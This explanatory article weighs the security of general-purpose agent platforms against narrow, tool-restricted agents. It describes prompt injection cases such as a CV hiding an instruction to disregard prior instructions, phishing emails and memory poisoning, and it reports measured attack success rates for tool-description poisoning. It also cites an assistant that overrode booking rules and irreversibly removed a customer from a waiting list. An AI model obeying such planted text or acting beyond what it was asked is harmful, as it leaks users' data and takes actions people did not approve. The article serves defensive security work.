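# General-purpose agent platforms and narrow, capability-restricted agents: the security trade-off

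## The two kinds of agent and the attacker they face

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools, one step at a time. While a chatbot produces text for a person to use, an agent can itself send an email, change a booking or delete a file. Companies now run both general-purpose platforms and narrow agents. The platforms have a command line, a browser and connections to many outside services, and they take on whatever task the owner types in. Narrow agents do one kind of job, such as handling airline reservations, and have only the few tools they need for it. A platform's wider range of tools and tasks makes it more useful to its owner, but also to an outsider who manages to steer it. An organisation therefore has to decide how much of that range to accept and under what controls.

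The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, offers a working one: a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal for its user. This definition covers many different systems, which have in common mostly the way they run.

### How an agent works

A company assistant that answers customer email, for example, reads each incoming message, looks up the sender in the customer database and sends a reply.

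This assistant's language model can only produce text. Ordinary software around it, usually called the harness, does the rest. The harness assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a list of the available tools and the new message, and passes it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to call a tool with particular inputs. If it returns a request, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and passes the extended prompt to the model. The software news site InfoQ (2026) describes this cycle in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, where it repeats until the model returns a closing message.

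For example, when a customer emails to ask where her order is, the model first receives the instructions and her email, and requests a database lookup. The harness fetches her record and adds it to the model's input. On the second pass, the model requests the email tool with a drafted answer, the harness sends it, and a third pass ends the turn.

Longer jobs work the same way, with more passes. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* says that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in one turn, and that the prompt grows as it goes, up to the limit of the context window (the most text a model can handle in a single call). By then most of the prompt may have come from files, web pages and databases, and little of it from the owner, but all of it can influence what the agent does next.

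A tool is a function the agent can call, such as reading a file or sending an email. An integration is a connection to an outside service, together with the credentials that let the agent act there. The assistant's link to the customer database is an integration. A channel is the route by which messages reach the agent, which is email in this example and might be chat or a web form elsewhere. A skill is an installable package of instructions and code that adds an ability to an agent.

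An agent's authority is everything it can do with the tools and credentials it holds at a given moment. This can be much wider than the job the developer intended. If the assistant's database key gives access to the full customer table, its authority covers the whole table, even if its instructions mention only the record of the person who wrote in.

### General-purpose and narrow agents

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She et al., 2026) distinguishes the two kinds of agent by the range of tasks they support and the tools they can use. A general-purpose agent takes an open-ended set of tasks and has broadly applicable tools. One of the paper's examples is OpenClaw, which can edit files, run commands and use the internet for its owner. A narrow agent ("domain-specific" in the paper) has a fixed scope and only the tools relevant to it. The paper's example is an airline's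 customer-support agent, which can look up or refund a ticket but cannot open a web page or run code of its own.

Real products fall on a scale between these two kinds of agent. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 published benchmarks for agent security and safety, gave each a single label, and counted 55 as general-purpose and 25 as domain-specific. They acknowledge that the underlying property is a spectrum and that the sorting took judgement.

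An agent can also be narrow by one half of the criterion and broad by the other. A coding agent has one field of work, but it needs a command line, which lets it do much of what a person at that computer could do. Hong and colleagues class Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as general-purpose for this sort of reason. Or suppose the company sets up its email assistant on a general platform, tells it to do nothing except answer customers, and leaves the platform's browser and command line switched on. The assistant then has broad authority despite its narrow instructions. An attacker who gets past the instructions can use those tools, so for security purposes this assistant belongs near the general-purpose end.

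### Prompt injection

Attackers get past an agent's instructions mainly through prompt injection, which is placing text in content the agent reads to make it follow their instructions instead. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs against a job description, and a candidate hides a line in his CV that tells the model to disregard its instructions and approve him for interview. The candidate has no access to the system and has only written a document that it will read.

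In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants an instruction in outside material that the agent reads. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the instruction in. The distinction is blurry for an assistant that answers public email, because anyone who writes to it is in some sense its user, and the same message can contain both an ordinary question and a planted instruction.

People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) uses "jailbreaking" for getting a model to violate its safety policies, and "prompt injection" for getting a model or application to treat an attacker's content as instructions. The goal of an injection may be a jailbreak, but it doesn't have to be. For example, the company assistant is meant to look up records and email them to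 people, so doing this is an attack only because of who asked and whose record it was.

The weakness resembles an older one, SQL injection, but David C argues that the resemblance misleads people. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to a database. A careless website inserts a visitor's form input directly into an SQL command, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can get the database to execute it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's input separately so that the database engine never interprets the input as a command. This works because the engine itself distinguishes commands from data.

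A language model has no such distinction between instructions and data. It takes a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The system prompt, the customer's email and the database record are all in that sequence. Developers can put markers around the untrusted parts, train the model to give priority to the developer's instructions, or run a detector over incoming text. David C regards all of these as attempts to add the distinction to a technology that does not make it. They can make an injection less likely to work, and he recommends some of them for that purpose, but they do not give the guarantee that a parameterised query gives. He thinks it "very possible" that prompt injection will never have a complete fix of that kind. This is an expert's judgement about current models, not a proof, and it leaves open how rare successful attacks could become.

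The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) similarly treats prompt injection as a vulnerability that agents inherit from their underlying language model. In its example, hidden prompts in a phishing email cause an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Six government agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released the guidance jointly, according to CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency.

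Prompt injection predates agents. A successful injection against a chatbot mostly produces a bad answer, which a person may or may not act on, but an agent can act on the injected instructions without anyone having to click on anything. The Frontier Model Forum describes an email from an unknown sender whose hidden instructions direct a user's email agent to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker.

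### The confused deputy

Programs that misuse their authority on behalf of a stranger are older than language models. In 1988 the systems architect Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, told a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a system directory and gave it permission to write to files there so that it could record usage statistics. The billing records were in the same directory. Users who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user who had learned the name of the billing file entered that. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

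Hardy finds a problem with each obvious fix. Barring the compiler from writing outside the user's own directory would block users who have good reasons to send output elsewhere. Barring it from the system directory would block users who have legitimate access and might want output there. Checking for the billing file by name would protect only that file. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the company gave the compiler its extra permission.

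Hardy argued that the compiler ran with both the user's authority and its own, and had no way to express which it meant to use for a given file. He proposed using capabilities, references that both identify a file and authorise its use. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for the output file, but can't give it one for the billing file because he doesn't have one.

The email assistant is in the same position as the compiler. The company has given it access to the customer database, and a stranger writes the text that prompts its next step. If the stranger's email gets the assistant to look up another customer, the database receives a valid request from an authorised program and answers it.

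David C considers the modern case worse because engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, while language models are "inherently confusable". Tymshare's compiler wrote its statistics and its debugging output in separate operations, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A model has no line of code marking where it stops acting for the company and starts acting for whoever wrote the email. He therefore advises designers to assume that the confusion will sometimes happen, to estimate the possible damage as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and to limit the agent's actions with ordinary program code outside the model.

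### Least privilege

The standard way to limit such damage is the principle of least privilege, which security engineers have taught since the 1970s. Every program and user should hold only the privileges that the job at hand requires. Nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, so the principle was originally meant to limit the damage any one flaw could do. Restricting privileges also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse.

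Least privilege limits the damage a confused deputy can do, but it doesn't make the deputy harder to confuse. If the Tymshare compiler had been allowed to write only to the statistics file, the billing records would have been safe, though the compiler would have been just as easy to trick into trying to overwrite them. For the company assistant, the principle suggests a database connection that returns only the record of the customer whose email is open and can't export the table or delete anything.

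Least privilege can reduce the data an agent can reach, but it cannot remove an ability that the agent's job requires. Even a heavily restricted assistant has to read mail from strangers, see private data and send messages out, a combination that the software developer Simon Willison named the lethal trifecta. Restricting it further would mean changing its job, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that restrictions on an agent's scope may make it less usable.

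### The attacker, and harm without one

A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what they can do, what they want and what is assumed to be out of their reach. Without one, calling an agent "secure" means little. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list seven types of attacker on language-model systems. The most important one for choosing between broad and narrow agents is the "external-content adversary", who controls material the system may later retrieve or summarise, such as web pages, PDFs, emails, support tickets or code repositories.

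This attacker can write to the company assistant's public customer-service address and put text into any attachment or page that the assistant will open. They cannot change the agent's code, system prompt or credentials. They want to extract customer records or trigger an action that the company cannot undo, such as a deletion or a payment, if the assistant has a tool for it. Even sending an email counts, because the company cannot recall a customer's file once a stranger has received it.

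An attacker may try more than once. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang stress that their attacker types can combine, and one of the other types submits many queries and adjusts them in response to the answers. An assistant that replies to every email gives its attacker this feedback.

This threat model excludes insiders with privileged access and supply-chain attackers, who tamper with the software itself, for instance by publishing a malicious skill. Both are real dangers, but they require other defences. For example, signing packages helps against a tampered plug-in but does little against a hostile email.

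Agents also cause harm without an attacker. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (August 2026) describes an Australian case in which an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. The user had asked for a booking but had not explicitly approved either action.

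Engineers conventionally use "security" when the source of harm is an adversary and "safety" when it is an accident. Hong and colleagues find this boundary hard to maintain in practice because one rule often guards against both. For example, requiring approval for refunds above $50 helps whether the bad refund comes from a planted instruction or an honest mistake. A company can estimate how often mistakes occur in ordinary use by testing a sample of ordinary messages, but an attacker looks for the rare message on which the agent fails and can then send it again.

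## How added tools, integrations and channels increase the risk

Giving an agent a new tool can help an outsider who plants text for the agent to read. How much it helps depends mostly on which other tools the agent already has. Supporters of narrow agents and of well-guarded platforms largely agree on this, but they disagree about how to respond.

### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three abilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and external communication that could carry data out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's planted instruction, collect the requested data and send it to the attacker.

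The theft fails if any one of the three is missing. If the company's email assistant could read strangers' messages and look up customer records but could not send anything, an attacker might still manipulate it, but the records would stay inside the company. Outsiders could not manipulate it if only employees could supply the text it reads, and it could not leak private data if it had no access to any.

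These abilities are easy to overlook because they do not match up one-to-one with tools. Willison points out that an email inbox holds private data and also accepts messages from any stranger. A tool that requests a web page or loads an image can also communicate externally, by including data in the request. In one of his examples, a single integration for the code-hosting service GitHub had all three abilities because it could read issues filed by the public, open private repositories and publish proposed changes that exposed data from them.

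That integration used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, in which each "server" offers a set of tools. Willison worries that MCP encourages users to mix tools from different developers. When researchers found thefts of this kind in finished products, the vendors usually fixed the problem by closing the outbound route, but no vendor can do that for a combination of tools the user has put together.

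Few tools have all three abilities. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined 12,230 tools from 1,360 public MCP servers. A language model picked likely candidates from the tools' descriptions, the team ran these in a working agent, and three reviewers checked the results at both stages. The tests confirmed 1,062 tools with at least one of the abilities: 487 take in outside text, 406 reach private data, 190 send data out, and only two do all three. These are probably undercounts, since about 30% of the servers required accounts that were hard to get. Even so, a company that approved tools one at a time would find almost none that could complete a theft alone.

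### Counting the possible theft paths

Suppose an agent reads from three sources that strangers can write to: a public inbox, web pages and a support forum. It can open two private stores (the customer database and a folder of contracts) and send data out by two routes (email and a chat service). Each possible theft path combines one source, one store and one route, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12.

Now the company adds a shell, a command line where the agent can run other programs. The shell can download a page, open a file and send data to another computer, so it acts as a fourth source, a third store and a third route. The count rises to 4 × 3 × 3 = 36. Zhao and colleagues likewise describe a command-execution tool from their census as one that an attacker can use at any stage of a theft. Adding a calculator instead would leave the count at 12, because a calculator takes in no outside text,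 reaches no private data and sends nothing.

| Change to the agent | Untrusted sources | Private stores | Outbound routes | Possible paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Add a calculator | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Add one outbound route | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| Add a shell | 4 | 3 | 3 | 36 |
| Remove both outbound routes | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The more tools an agent already has, the more paths a new one adds. One more outbound route adds six paths here, one for each pairing of a source and a store, but it would add a hundred to an agent with ten sources and ten stores. Doubling the number of sources, stores and outbound routes produces eight times as many theft paths. That is fast, but *Trivial Trojans* (2025), which demonstrates the theft of banking data through a minimal MCP server, overstates it by describing the growth as exponential.

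The count leaves out how likely each path is to work. Zhao and colleagues built ten chains of three tools and tried each one ten times in Cursor, a coding client, with automatic execution on. The most effective chain leaked data in eight trials and five chains leaked it in one to three. One chain, which combined a web scraper, a work-planning board and a catalogue of music collections, never leaked any. The team concluded that a model is harder to steer through tools that have little to do with each other.

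The paths also share one model, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Zhao and colleagues took the chain that had leaked in eight trials and ran it on several models, with three wordings of the planted instruction and five client programs. With the same tools, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet leaked nothing in 75 trials each, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked in 53 of 75. The wordings were fixed in advance, so the trials did not test how the first two models would do against an attacker who adapts. Going from 12 to 36 paths therefore may not triple the chance of a theft, but the defender has to consider three times as many paths, and the attacker needs only one that works.

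The trifecta also covers only data theft. An attacker who wants an agent to delete data or issue a false refund needs only a source of untrusted text and a tool that makes the change. The agent doesn't need access to private data or a way to send data out. If it has three sources of untrusted text and one refund tool, there are three paths to a false refund, and removing its ability to send email would close none of them.

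### Experiments that vary the tools

Few published experiments vary an agent's tools and measure attack success, and most of those change the number of tools rather than what the tools can do. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a large experiment of this kind, tested MCP gateways, the software that sits between an agent and its tool servers and determines which tools the model sees. Some gateways show the model every tool at once, while others make it search for the tools it needs.

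Zheng and colleagues added 0, 500, 1,000 or 1,500 unrelated tools to each task in customer management, finance and travel. The added tools had real tools' descriptions but returned an error when called, so they created no new attack paths. Attack success did not rise. With OpenClaw running on GPT-5.1, attacks through malicious text in a tool succeeded 51.5% of the time on gateways that showed the agent every tool, and this rate fell to 40.6% as the number of added tools grew. On gateways that required the agent to search for tools, the rate stayed near 16%. With GPT-5.4 in a different harness, the rate fell from 53.9% to 45.1% on gateways that showed every tool and was near 31% on those that required a search.

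Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap between the gateways to search, which returned only some tools and so gave the attacker's text fewer chances to enter the prompt. The kind of gateway made little difference to attacks planted in the data that tools returned. Each condition had a single run, so the decline may be partly noise, but the results give no evidence that harmless tools make an agent easier to attack.

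Some of the low attack success rates in the same study reflect agents that were bad at completing any task, including the attacker's. One search-based gateway paired with GPT-5.1 let through only 11.3% of indirect attacks, but it also completed only 23.3% of ordinary tasks.

A small pilot in *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) reduced the number of tools shown to the model. Attacks succeeded in 14.8% of 108 runs in the plain set-up and in none of 108 when the model saw an average of about 2.4 tools. The paper attributes this largely to the fact that the tools the attacker needed were usually unavailable. The pilot tested one agent on six tasks, and only one style of attack ever succeeded. The component that chose the tools could also be manipulated. In 39 of 39 tasks, it selected a malicious tool whose description said it must be selected. Hiding tools for each task therefore protects the agent only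 if an attacker cannot influence which tools are chosen.

An attack can also fail against a larger tool set simply because the attacker prepared for a smaller one. *SEAL* (2026) reports that an attack tuned on an agent with three tools failed completely against the same small model with 20. When tuned on larger sets, the attack succeeded 66.67% of the time with 20 tools.

There is less evidence on how the kind of tool affects risk. *Your Harness is Not Secure* (2025) reports that a penetration-testing tool set raised attack success in Cursor by 53.85% on the first attempt, but the user was the attacker in that test. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) found that, with models from 2024, attacks spread from one tool server to another in 61.3% of attempts with MCP and 19.7% without it. None of these experiments adds sources, stores and outbound routes one at a time, so the claim that the number of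 paths multiplies rests on logic, with little direct measurement to support it.

### New channels bring new senders

Suppose a company has an internal assistant that only employees can message, then connects it to the chat window on its public website. The original threat model assumed that outsiders could not message the assistant directly. That assumption is now false, although nobody has changed the language model, its instructions or its existing tools.

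A channel usually carries both incoming messages and outgoing replies, so it can be both a source and an outbound route. Adding a public chat channel to the agent with 12 theft paths would give it 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 paths.

Each channel also has its own way of identifying the sender. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes OpenClaw's adapters for 15 messaging platforms, each of which checks the sender against its own list before passing the message to a common queue. An outsider who gets past any one of the 15 checks reaches the same agent, with the same tools.

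Once a message is in the prompt, how the model treats it depends partly on informal cues, such as the channel it came through and who appears to have sent it. According to *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026), agents give the same content different weight depending on whether it arrives through a messaging protocol, a tool, memory or an outside document. *ClawSafety* (2026) tested the effect of the sender's apparent identity with planted emails and secret tokens. With the same malicious content, the agent leaked all 40 tokens when the sender's name matched a colleague named in its workspace, and 19 of 40 when the workspace gave only job titles. Information about colleagues makes an office assistant more useful, but in this test it also made the agent more likely to leak secrets.

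Ordinary program code can check senders more dependably than a model can. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that attacks in prepared multi-turn conversations succeeded in 31.2% of trials across a range of models. When a filter removed every message without a valid cryptographic signature before it reached the model, the rate fell to 0.88%. Signature checks suit channels between known parties, such as two systems in one company. A company cannot require signatures from strangers who write to its customer-service address, and even a correctly identified customer may forward a document that someone else wrote.

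### Memory connects separate sessions

Without memory, an attack that relies on the trifecta needs all three abilities in one session. A company could try to keep them apart by having its agent read outside documents in sessions without an email tool, and write emails in sessions without access to those documents. But if both kinds of session share a memory, the agent's own notes become an untrusted source. An instruction saved in the first kind of session can take effect in the second, even though neither session has the full trifecta on its own.

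Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, tested this over four sessions, wiping the conversation history between them. The attacker could place documents in the company's document store but could not touch the agent's instructions, tools or memory. In the first session, the user asked the agent to look up compliance rules and save them, and the planted documents were disguised as such a rule. Two ordinary sessions followed. In the fourth, the user asked the agent to review its stored policies and draft a status email.

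Of 29 hosted models from three vendors, seven sent the sensitive document to the attacker in at least nine of ten runs, and 11 more did so in some runs. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never sent it in 40 runs each, but they sent almost no email because the user had asked only for a draft. When Leong changed the last request so that the user supplied the email's content and asked the agent to send it, the three models leaked the document in 20, 5 and 6 of 20 runs respectively. An instruction stored in memory can therefore have no effect until an ordinary request gives the agent a reason to act on it.

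Anthropic's larger models mostly did not save the planted rule. In a separate test, removing the memory-recall tool stopped the attack on eight of nine open-weight models, but some other models found the planted documents in the store again and rebuilt the instruction from them. Leong's tools were simulated, and the store held only three documents, two of them malicious, so the agent was almost certain to see the planted text. The rates measure what models do after exposure, not how often an attacker would achieve that exposure in a real company with thousands of documents.

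### Third-party skills bring outside text inside

The threat model so far leaves out attackers who tamper with the software itself. Installing a stranger's skill makes these attackers relevant, because its author then supplies part of that software.

A malicious web page has to reach the agent at the right moment, whereas a skill persists, can carry code and defines a workflow for the agent to follow, as *PACE* (2026) points out. Suwansathit and colleagues explain that OpenClaw also loads a skill's instructions into the model's context at the start of a session and treats them as coming from a trusted source. An attacker who writes a malicious skill therefore does not have to make the model mistake data for instructions, because the platform already presents the text as instructions.

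Tools from outside developers raise a similar problem even before the agent calls them, because the model chooses among tools by reading descriptions that someone else wrote. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), injected descriptions led to malicious tool calls in 59% of tests on average, with rates of 78% for GPT-5.4, 62% for Gemini 2.5 and 38% for Claude Opus. The agents still completed 81% of the users' own tasks, so a user who looked only at the result would often have seen nothing wrong.

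An outside tool can also exploit the access of other tools connected to the same assistant. *Trivial Trojans* argues that any MCP server a user installs can reach the other servers' data through the assistant, and that users have no immediate way to set boundaries between them. For example, a weather tool without permission to read a bank account could still get the account data if its output can make the assistant use the banking tool and hand over the result.

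A benign skill can also raise the risk. If it fetches news articles or reads a public forum, it adds an untrusted source and creates new paths from that source to a private store and an outbound route.

### Rules and tests multiply

The company has to decide what the agent may do with each combination and then check that the agent complies. A rule for the email tool alone is rarely enough, because the right decision depends on all three factors in the path count: where the request came from, which data it concerns and where the data will go. For example, sending a customer's order history to her own address is fine when she has asked for it, but not when the request came from a web page that the agent read.

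A shell is harder to restrict than a refund tool, where a rule can check the amount and the customer. The possible uses of a shell are open-ended, so a rule has to be based on what a command will do, and many differently written commands can have the same effect. Suwansathit and colleagues found this difficulty in OpenClaw's command filter.

In Zhao and colleagues' census, reviewers spent 214 hours checking tools one at a time, on top of 255 hours of automated analysis. The confirmed tools could in principle form 487 × 406 × 190 chains, or about 37.6 million, and the team built and tested ten of them. A single agent has far fewer possible chains, because no user installs every tool, but someone who approves tools for a public catalogue cannot know which chains a user will assemble.

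If the rules are broad, their number can grow more slowly than the number of paths. A company could, for instance, block every outbound route as soon as the agent has read untrusted text. That one rule would cover all 12 paths in the example, and all 36 after the company adds a shell, as long as the software recognises the shell as an outbound route. But it would also stop the email assistant from answering any customer. To allow replies, the company would have to write exceptions, and each one would again have to specify which sources, data and recipients it covers.

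### What attack-surface measurement counts

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can influence it or extract something from it. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) applies the idea to agents, describing added capabilities as directly increasing the attack surface. Software engineers were comparing the exposure of different systems long before there were agents. *An Attack Surface Metric* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) proposes a formal way to measure attack surface, and *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of SAP Business Applications* (Manadhata, Karabulut and Wing, 2008) describes an earlier application of the method to business software.

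The measurement covers three kinds of resource. Methods are the parts of the program that receive data from outside or send data out. Channels are the means of connecting to the system, such as network sockets. Untrusted data items are files and other stored data that both the system and the attacker can reach. Each resource gets a weight equal to its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker needs to gain access to it. Suppose a method that runs with full administrator privileges has a damage potential of 5. Its weight is 5 if anyone can call it (an effort of 1), but only 1 if the caller must be an administrator (an effort of 5). The measurement consists of three total weights, one for each kind of resource.

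Parts of this apply well to agents. Manadhata and colleagues stress that a large attack surface means an attacker can probably exploit whatever flaws a program has with less effort and do more damage, not that the program has many flaws. Likewise, adding a shell to a language model increases what an attacker can do by manipulating the model, even though it doesn't make the model easier to manipulate. The category of untrusted data items also fits an agent's memory and document store, because an attacker can use both to reach the agent indirectly.

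The totals fit less well because they add up the weights of individual resources, while the danger comes from how resources combine. If every resource in the earlier example has a weight of 1, the agent with three sources, two stores and two outbound routes scores 7. An agent with seven untrusted sources and nothing else also scores 7, although it has no theft path. Heavier weights for dangerous tools help, but a tool's weight stays the same whatever other tools the agent has.

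The effort term is based on the assumption that attackers must acquire access rights before they can use a protected resource. But an agent is a confused deputy that already holds those rights, so a password on the customer database does not slow down an attacker who can get the agent to query it.

The method also counts a routine as an indirect entry point if it receives outside data through another routine. Engineers can trace these flows in the code of a conventional program, but in an agent, text from any tool goes into the model's prompt and can influence the input to any other tool. Almost every tool therefore counts as an entry point, so the label no longer helps identify the dangerous ones.

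*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) proposes a measure for agents that counts the medium- and high-risk tools visible to the model at each step of a task. A weighted version scores each tool by its risk, so a tool for transferring funds counts more than one for editing a calendar. Measuring at each step suits an agent whose tools change as it works, but the result is still a sum. An agent with no tools would score perfectly, so the paper also reports how often legitimate tasks fail because a tool the agent needed was never visible to it.

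## The case for restricting an agent to one job

An organisation can respond to these risks by giving an agent a single job and only the tools that job needs. This makes the agent less useful, but it lets the organisation state in advance what the agent will never do. Supporters of restriction think this trade-off is worthwhile wherever even one incident would be intolerable.

Hong and colleagues make this argument for companies. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home may accept some risk to their own files, but a company has to answer for the damage its agent does, and one leaked patient database or irreversible payment can do severe damage. The company needs to know which actions it can rule out even while someone is attacking the agent, and it can't learn that from how the agent usually behaves.

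Suppose an agent resists 999 of every 1,000 hostile emails. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n emails succeeds is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or 63% for 1,000 emails and 95% for 3,000. If the model failed half as often, the attacker would need only about twice as many emails for the same chance of success. Real attempts are not independent. The company may notice the emails and block the sender, but the attacker may also learn from each reply.

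A check in ordinary program code doesn't weaken under repeated attempts. If the refund function rejects any refund above $50 that lacks a manager's approval, the thousandth email requesting one fails for the same reason as the first. This holds only if the check is correct and the agent has no other way to move money.

An engineer can be sure that an agent has no way around a restriction only if the agent's abilities form a short, closed list. The airline agent that Hong and colleagues studied has 16 tools and can do nothing else, so an engineer can go through them and decide when each may run. If an agent has a shell, the engineer has to list what it must not do, and it can still do anything they forget to list.

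### Which agents have written rules

Hong and colleagues looked for such rules in 80 agent security and safety benchmarks, which they selected from 553 candidates in a search of papers from January 2022 to March 2026. For each benchmark, they asked whether its designers gave the agent any rules and whether the rules were verifiable, meaning that someone with a record of the agent's actions could tell whether it had complied.

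| Rules given to the agent | General-purpose benchmarks | Domain-specific benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 11 |
| Goals with undefined terms | 14 | 5 |
| Verifiable rules for all tasks | 0 | 5 |
| Verifiable rules for single tasks | 1 | 1 |
| Unclear | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 55 | 25 |

An instruction to refuse anything "unsafe" is hard to verify if it doesn't define "unsafe". An airline benchmark's rule that the agent cannot help once any part of the flight has been flown can be checked against the flight record. A rule for a single task, such as asking permission before creating a group on the code-hosting site GitLab, can be just as precise but covers only that task.

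Benchmark designers who wrote no rules expected the agent to use common sense, but they disagreed about what that meant. MobileSafetyBench calls for an agent to always ask before it shares private information, while another benchmark, MPCI, calls for the agent to judge for itself whether sharing suits the social context.

Five of the 25 domain-specific benchmarks have verifiable rules for all tasks, while none of the 55 general-purpose ones do. Chance alone would put all five in the domain-specific group about once in 450 times. But four of the five concern customer service, so their designers may have copied the practice from one another.

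Most of the narrow benchmarks lacked such rules too. The team considered writing rules for the other 20 from their test data, but found that the expected answers often conflicted. For example, CRMArena-Pro, a test of agents that manage customer relationships, has two almost identical questions about whether a sales lead is qualified, but the agent is required to answer one and refuse the other on privacy grounds.

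One objection to using benchmarks in this way is that they show only which rules researchers wrote, not which rules could be written. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks may reflect researchers' interests more than companies' needs. Some designers also leave rules out deliberately, to see what a model does without them. AgentHarm, for example, tests whether an agent refuses to forge a passport when nobody has told it to put safety first.

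Some verifiable rules also don't depend on the agent's job. "Ask the owner before deleting a file" makes sense for any agent, and code can enforce it wherever the agent deletes files through a known tool. The count therefore can't show that it's impossible to write rules for general-purpose agents.

Many of the rules a company cares about concern its own business, and nobody can write those rules before knowing what the agent will do. To forbid an agent from cancelling a flight that has already been flown, an engineer has to know that the agent deals with flights, which tool cancels them and where the flight records are. The owner of a general-purpose agent may later give it a job that nobody anticipated, so engineers can't write all of these rules in advance.

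### Enforcing the rules in code

A written rule protects the company only if something enforces it. Developers often put the rules in the system prompt and rely on the model to follow them. They may add a neural guardrail, a second model that reviews what the agent reads or does, but an attacker may be able to fool both. A symbolic guardrail enforces the rule in ordinary program code, so its decision doesn't depend on how persuasive the attacker's text is.

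Hong and colleagues describe six kinds, with examples from an airline-ticket agent:

| Kind of guardrail | What the code does | Airline example |
|---|---|---|
| API validation | Checks a tool call against the company's records before running it | Cancel a ticket only if it belongs to the user |
| Schema constraint | Rejects model output that does not have an allowed form | Accept only a valid call to an airline tool or a message to the user |
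| Temporal logic | Enforces the order of actions | Block all other tools until the user has logged in |
| Information flow | Controls where data can go | Keep other passengers' details from reaching the agent |
| User confirmation | Asks the user directly, without leaving it to the model | Ask before every cancellation |
| Response template | Replaces the model's wording with fixed text | Show a standard summary after a cancellation |

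Suppose an attacker gets the airline agent to try to cancel a stranger's ticket. Although the model has already made its mistake, the cancellation function checks whether the ticket belongs to the current user and returns an error because it does not. The agent can read the error and try something else, which may be why these checks did not reduce task success in the team's experiments.

In Hong and colleagues' version of this check, the model supplies both the user's identity and the ticket number. This catches accidental mistakes, but an attacker who can make the model supply another user's ticket number may also be able to make it supply that user's identity. A company that expects prompt injection should have the function take the identity from the login session, which the model can't change.

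To find out how many rules these guardrails could enforce, the team examined the policies of three narrow agents: the customer-service agent, an in-car voice assistant and an assistant for electronic medical records. They broke each policy into single requirements and removed those that only gave information or that the agent could not affect. They judged 93 of the remaining 126 (74%) to be enforceable in code: 42 of 51 for customer service, 17 of 18 for the in-car assistant and 34 of 57 for medical records.

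Most of the guardrails would be easy to build. Simple checks, mostly API validation, cover 88 of the 93 enforceable requirements (95%). The other five, all medical, need temporal logic or information-flow control, which take more engineering.

Narrow tools help simplify the checks. The original medical benchmark gave its agent two generic tools for sending requests to the records system. Before adding any guardrails, Hong and colleagues replaced these with eight tools, one for each function of the system. A condition for ordering a drug is easier to write when the agent has a tool for that task.

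The medical policy is artificial, because the medical benchmark originally had no security rules. The team had GPT-5.2 write 50 rules from a description of the assistant and its tools. They added 38 more from an automated hazard analysis, which identifies how a system could cause harm and derives rules to prevent it. No expert checked whether a hospital would want these rules.

The model-generated medical policy had the lowest enforceable share of the three, at 60%, so it did not inflate the overall result by favoring rules that suit a computer program. Without it, the overall share rises to 59 of 69, or 86%, but that figure relies on only two policies. The team never built ten of the 34 medical guardrails because it lacked the knowledge they required, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

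The percentages count every requirement equally, regardless of how much harm it prevents. The 33 requirements that code could not enforce concern the agent's tone, invented facts, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. An attacker gains little from a wrong tone but may gain money by getting around a rule that depends on common sense. For example, the customer-service agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and a model has to determine whether the customer has done so.

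Developers can sometimes replace such a rule with a cruder one. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can check this perfectly, but the tool would stay blocked for a customer who writes that she wants something for her ruined weekend.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Unlike rules about flights and refunds, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) can apply to an agent with any job. It concerns three properties:

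- A: the agent can process untrustworthy input.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

Meta says that until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session. An agent that needs all three should not act on its own. At a minimum, a person or some other reliable check has to approve its actions.

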